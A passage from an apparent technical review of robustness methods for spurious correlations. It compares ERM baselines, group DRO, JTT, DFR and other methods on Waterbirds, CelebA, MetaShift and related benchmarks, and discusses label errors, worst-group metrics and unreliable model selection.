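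### Why ERM scores anywhere from 60.0% to 85.5%

The four ERM results in the table span 25.5 points, while the five original results for other methods span 6.6. The choice of ERM baseline can therefore affect a comparison more than the choice of method.

Training length and regularisation can produce differences this large on their own, as Sagawa and colleagues found when they stopped ERM early or strengthened its weight penalty. Long training seems to suit ERM on Waterbirds, since the five best settings in the search by Idrissi and colleagues trained for an average of 208 passes.

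Model selection probably explains much of the 85.5%. When Idrissi and colleagues chose models by average validation accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, ERM's worst-group accuracy fell by 15.6 points, averaged over their four datasets. Among their five best ERM settings on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy ranged from 79.4% to 85.6%. The five best settings for group subsampling were only 1.1 points apart, so a shorter search would have lowered ERM's result more than subsampling's.

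Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues measured ERM's 80.8% worst-group accuracy on a corrected version of Waterbirds, and they attribute the increase from the 60% reported by Sagawa and colleagues to the corrections. But the two figures come from different teams' training runs, so the training procedure changed along with the images. The weight penalty can't explain the difference, because it was 0.0001 in both runs. Two other teams reached 74.9% and 85.5% on the uncorrected images. Group DRO reached 89.3% on the corrected images and 90.5% in its original paper, which would be surprising if the corrections had made the worst group 20 points easier. Running the same code on both versions would show how much the corrections contribute.

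### How much of a claimed gain depends on the baseline

The next table subtracts each ERM baseline from the original result of three methods.

| ERM baseline | Gain of JTT (86.7%) | Gain of group DRO (90.5%) | Gain of DFR (92.9%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60.0% | 26.7 points | 30.5 points | 32.9 points |
| 74.9% | 11.8 points | 15.6 points | 18.0 points |
| 80.8% (corrected images) | 5.9 points | 9.7 points | 12.1 points |
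| 85.5% | 1.2 points | 5.0 points | 7.4 points |

Replacing the weakest baseline with the strongest removes 96% of JTT's gain and 78% of DFR's. Comparing the gains claimed in different papers is even more misleading. Group DRO gained 30.5 points over the ERM baseline in its own paper, while DFR gained 18.0 points over the one in its paper, even though DFR reached the higher accuracy.

A fair baseline has access to the same labels as the method, so JTT should be compared with an ERM network chosen by worst-group validation accuracy. Idrissi and colleagues compared them and found almost no difference on Waterbirds, with 85.6% for JTT and 85.5% for ERM. On CelebA, JTT did worse, at 75.6% compared with 79.7%, though its results varied by 7.7 points across runs.

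That comparison may be a little unfair to JTT, because every method got 50 trials and JTT has more settings to tune than ERM. On Waterbirds, ERM had only 105 possible combinations of learning rate, weight penalty and batch size. JTT's two extra settings raise the number to 1,890, so 50 trials covered less than 3% of them. However, a practitioner with limited computing time would face the same problem.

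### Faults in the Waterbirds images and labels

Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues describe two faults in Waterbirds. Some of the background photographs already contained birds, so an image labelled "landbird" can also show a waterbird. They removed such images by hand. Some landbird species were also mislabelled as waterbirds, which they attribute to similar species names. They corrected these labels.

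They don't say which names were confused, but "tern" is a plausible candidate. Liu and colleagues list terns among the waterbirds, and a text search for "tern" would also match any species whose name begins with "Western" or "Eastern".

Even one mislabelled species could change measured accuracy by more than the difference between the best methods. Waterbirds contains 11,788 images of 200 species, or about 59 per species, and 2,663 of the images are labelled "waterbird". One landbird species mislabelled as waterbirds would therefore make up about 2% of the images with that label. A network that recognised every bird correctly would then lose about two points on waterbirds on land, unless it had also learned the labelling error from the training set.

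CUB, the source of the birds, has its own label errors. *Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* (2020) uses a corrected version that leaves out 119 images whose true species wasn't one of CUB's 200. Waterbirds has as many images as CUB, so it presumably still includes those 119, about 1% of the total. Most species errors should be harmless in Waterbirds, because a sparrow labelled as the wrong kind of sparrow is still correctly labelled a landbird.

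Idrissi and colleagues swap the names of the two classes, as Kirichenko and colleagues do. The swap doesn't change any of the accuracies, but it can mislead a reader about which birds a network gets wrong.

### Which kinds of shift the methods help with

In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used their SubpopBench benchmark to compare 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records, training more than 10,000 models. For each algorithm and dataset, they tried 16 random combinations of settings, then reran the best one with three random seeds.

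They distinguish four ways in which the training data can differ from the test data:

- **Spurious correlation:** an attribute, such as the background, goes with the label in training but not in testing.
- **Attribute imbalance:** some values of the attribute are rarer than others in training.
- **Class imbalance:** some labels are rarer than others in training.
- **Attribute generalisation:** some values of the attribute appear only in testing.

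A dataset can have several of these at once, and Waterbirds has the first three. Yang and colleagues then balanced the data used to train either the feature extractor or the last layer, and measured how much worst-group accuracy changed compared with ERM.

| Kind of shift | Balanced feature extractor | Balanced last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | −0.3 points | +8.1 points |
| Attribute imbalance | +1.1 points | 0.0 points |
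| Class imbalance | −0.2 points | +11.9 points |
| Attribute generalisation | −0.4 points | −0.4 points |

The second column of results supports the earlier finding that the last layer causes much of the problem when there is a spurious correlation. But balancing the last layer did nothing for rare attributes, and neither kind of balancing helped with attributes missing from the training data, which would include unfamiliar backgrounds.

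### Does the ranking survive on other backgrounds?

Yang and colleagues report their main results for the hardest case, with no group labels in training or validation. Without these labels, methods that normally balance groups balance classes instead. The table below shows worst-group accuracy for some of the methods. CRT trains a network normally and then retrains its last layer on class-balanced data. ImageNetBG is Yang and colleagues' adaptation of ImageNet-9.

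| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift | ImageNetBG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.1% | 57.6% | 82.1% | 76.8% |
| Group DRO, by class | 73.1% | 68.3% | 83.1% | 76.4% |
| JTT | 71.2% | 48.3% | 82.6% | 77.0% |
| LfF | 75.0% | 53.0% | 72.3% | 70.1% |
| DFR | 89.0% | 73.7% | 81.4% | 74.4% |
| CRT | 76.3% | 69.6% | 83.1% | 78.2% |

The ranking doesn't survive. Of the 17 methods in the full table, DFR comes first on Waterbirds by 11.5 points, but twelfth on MetaShift and fifteenth on ImageNetBG, below ERM on both. ERM is last on Waterbirds and eleventh on MetaShift. The rank correlation between the Waterbirds and MetaShift results is about 0.04, so a method's place on one says almost nothing about its place on the other. (That calculation counts two of the methods once, because they give identical results when there are no group labels.)

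Much of DFR's lead on Waterbirds may come from the validation set. If Yang and colleagues fitted the last layer to validation images, as the original method does, balancing the classes would also have balanced the groups, because each class in that set is split evenly between the backgrounds. CRT's much lower 76.3% fits this explanation if CRT retrained the last layer on the skewed training images.

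The methods also have less room to improve on ERM in MetaShift. Its smallest group makes up 8.6% of the training images, compared with 1.2% in Waterbirds, and ERM scores 82.1%. All the methods except LfF score between 79.0% and 85.1%. If the 874 test images have the same group proportions as the training images, the smallest group has only about 75 of them, and sampling error alone could change most of the ranking. The low rank correlation is therefore partly noise, but DFR clearly lacks the large lead it has on Waterbirds.

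"MetaShift" also refers to more than one task. Luo and colleagues measured a worst-group accuracy of 64.2% for ERM on their version, 18 points lower than here. Their large gains from generated images were therefore made on a version with more room for improvement.

Yang and colleagues list no attribute labels for ImageNetBG, so its worst "group" is presumably whichever of the nine classes has the lowest accuracy. Worst-group accuracy there is therefore a weaker test of background reliance than the accuracy gap between Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand.

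The ranking of methods changes again on Spawrious. In Roder and Schweighofer's experiments, AutoBackSwap led on Waterbirds but did worse than both ERM and group DRO on the easiest version of Spawrious, although it beat ERM on the hardest.

### What worst-group accuracy leaves out

Worst-group accuracy is a form of recall, since it measures the share of a group's images that a network classifies correctly. It doesn't measure precision, the share of images assigned to a class that belong to it. Yang and colleagues found that on some datasets, models with higher worst-group accuracy had lower precision on their worst class, and that the relation was nearly linear.

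Suppose one classifier recognises 90% of waterbirds and 98% of landbirds, and another recognises 95% of each. Precision depends on the mix of classes, so this example uses the Waterbirds training mix of 1,113 waterbirds and 3,682 landbirds.

| Classifier | Waterbirds found | Landbirds called "waterbird" | Precision for "waterbird" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 98% | 1,002 | 74 | 93% |
| 95% and 95% | 1,057 | 184 | 85% |

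The second classifier has higher worst-group accuracy but produces more than twice as many false waterbirds. This hardly matters for bird pictures, but in a medical test where the rare class is a disease, it would mean more false alarms. Yang and colleagues give diagnosis as the main reason to report metrics besides worst-group accuracy.

### Choosing a model by its worst class

Researchers without group labels can still use class labels to choose the model with the highest worst-class accuracy on the validation images. Yang and colleagues compared this rule with an ideal one that picks the model with the highest worst-group accuracy. Over six datasets, worst-group accuracy averaged 1.8 points below the ideal when models were chosen by worst-class accuracy, and 15.0 points below when they were chosen by overall accuracy. On CelebA, the gaps were 5.0 and 18.6 points.

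This is an easy improvement and hard to argue against when there are no group labels. But results on Waterbirds overstate how well the rule would work on ordinary validation data. The Waterbirds validation set splits each class evenly between the two backgrounds, so a classifier that uses only the background gets 50% of each class right, and the rule rejects it in favour of one that recognises 94% of the birds in every group. If the validation set had the training mix, the background classifier would get 95% of each class right, and the rule would prefer it.

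CelebA's validation images have roughly the same mix of groups as its training images, so its 5.0-point loss may be a better guide. Only 5.7% of the blond people in the training set are men, so a network could misclassify all of them and still get 94% of the blond class right.

### Two validation images per minority group

Group labels on the validation images help only if the rare groups have enough images. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested several methods with very few images from those groups. For most tasks, they drew 800 training and 200 validation images and gave each minority group 1% of each set, or eight training images and two validation images. They trained ResNet-18s from random weights and didn't use Waterbirds.

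The "Squares" task is the closest to background reliance, since its label depends on the brightness of a small square and its spurious feature is the brightness of the background. Other tasks included hair colour in CelebA and the growth stage of ovarian follicles. The follicle data had larger minority groups, with at least 93 training images in each.

The comparison includes two methods that this report has not yet described. RR-ClArC penalises a network for responding to the direction in its feature space that represents the spurious feature. Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) alters each image just enough to change the network's prediction. A teacher then checks whether the true class has changed. If it hasn't, CFKD adds the altered image to the training set with its original label.

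| Method | Squares, worst group | CelebA hair colour, worst group | Follicles, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1.8% | 38.2% | 48.1% |
| DFR | 4.8% | 35.8% | 70.8% |
| Group DRO | 50.3% | 39.4% | 66.7% |
| RR-ClArC | 53.6% | 55.8% | 66.7% |
| CFKD | 88.3% | 52.1% | 66.7% |

(The Squares and CelebA columns are for the version with two minority groups.)

Delzer and Bender chose most of the models by the mean of the four group accuracies on the validation set. When a group has two validation images, one image changes that group's accuracy by 50 points and the mean by 12.5. A network that recognises 40% of a minority group has a 16% chance of getting both images right. Among 20 such networks with independent errors, the chance that at least one gets both right is 97%. A network that recognises 80% of the group will miss at least one of the two images 36% of the time, so the search can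 easily reject the better network.

One method in the study removes the spurious direction at a chosen layer of the network. In the version of the hair-colour task with one minority group, applying it at layer 1 gave the highest validation accuracy, but applying it at layer 6 gave the highest test accuracy. Group DRO on Squares even had a higher mean group accuracy with automatically inferred group labels (64.2%) than with the true ones (61.3%). Delzer and Bender attribute such reversals mainly to unreliable model selection.

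DFR's low scores don't mean that its original results were wrong. Delzer and Bender refitted the last layer on reused training images, usually 32 in all, and in most cases the network already classified them perfectly, so there was almost no loss left to reduce. They acknowledge that held-out images would probably have worked better, but they wanted every method to start from the same network and data. Training from random weights also handicaps DFR, as it did on Waterbirds. With more images per group on the follicle task, DFR had the highest worst-group accuracy of any method in the study.

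There are also reasons to be cautious about CFKD's lead. Its teacher, which stood in for a human expert, was a network trained on data with equal groups, so CFKD had information the other methods lacked. It also used the teacher's judgments to decide when to stop, rather than relying on two images per group. Bender is one of CFKD's developers, so a different team would need to repeat the comparison.
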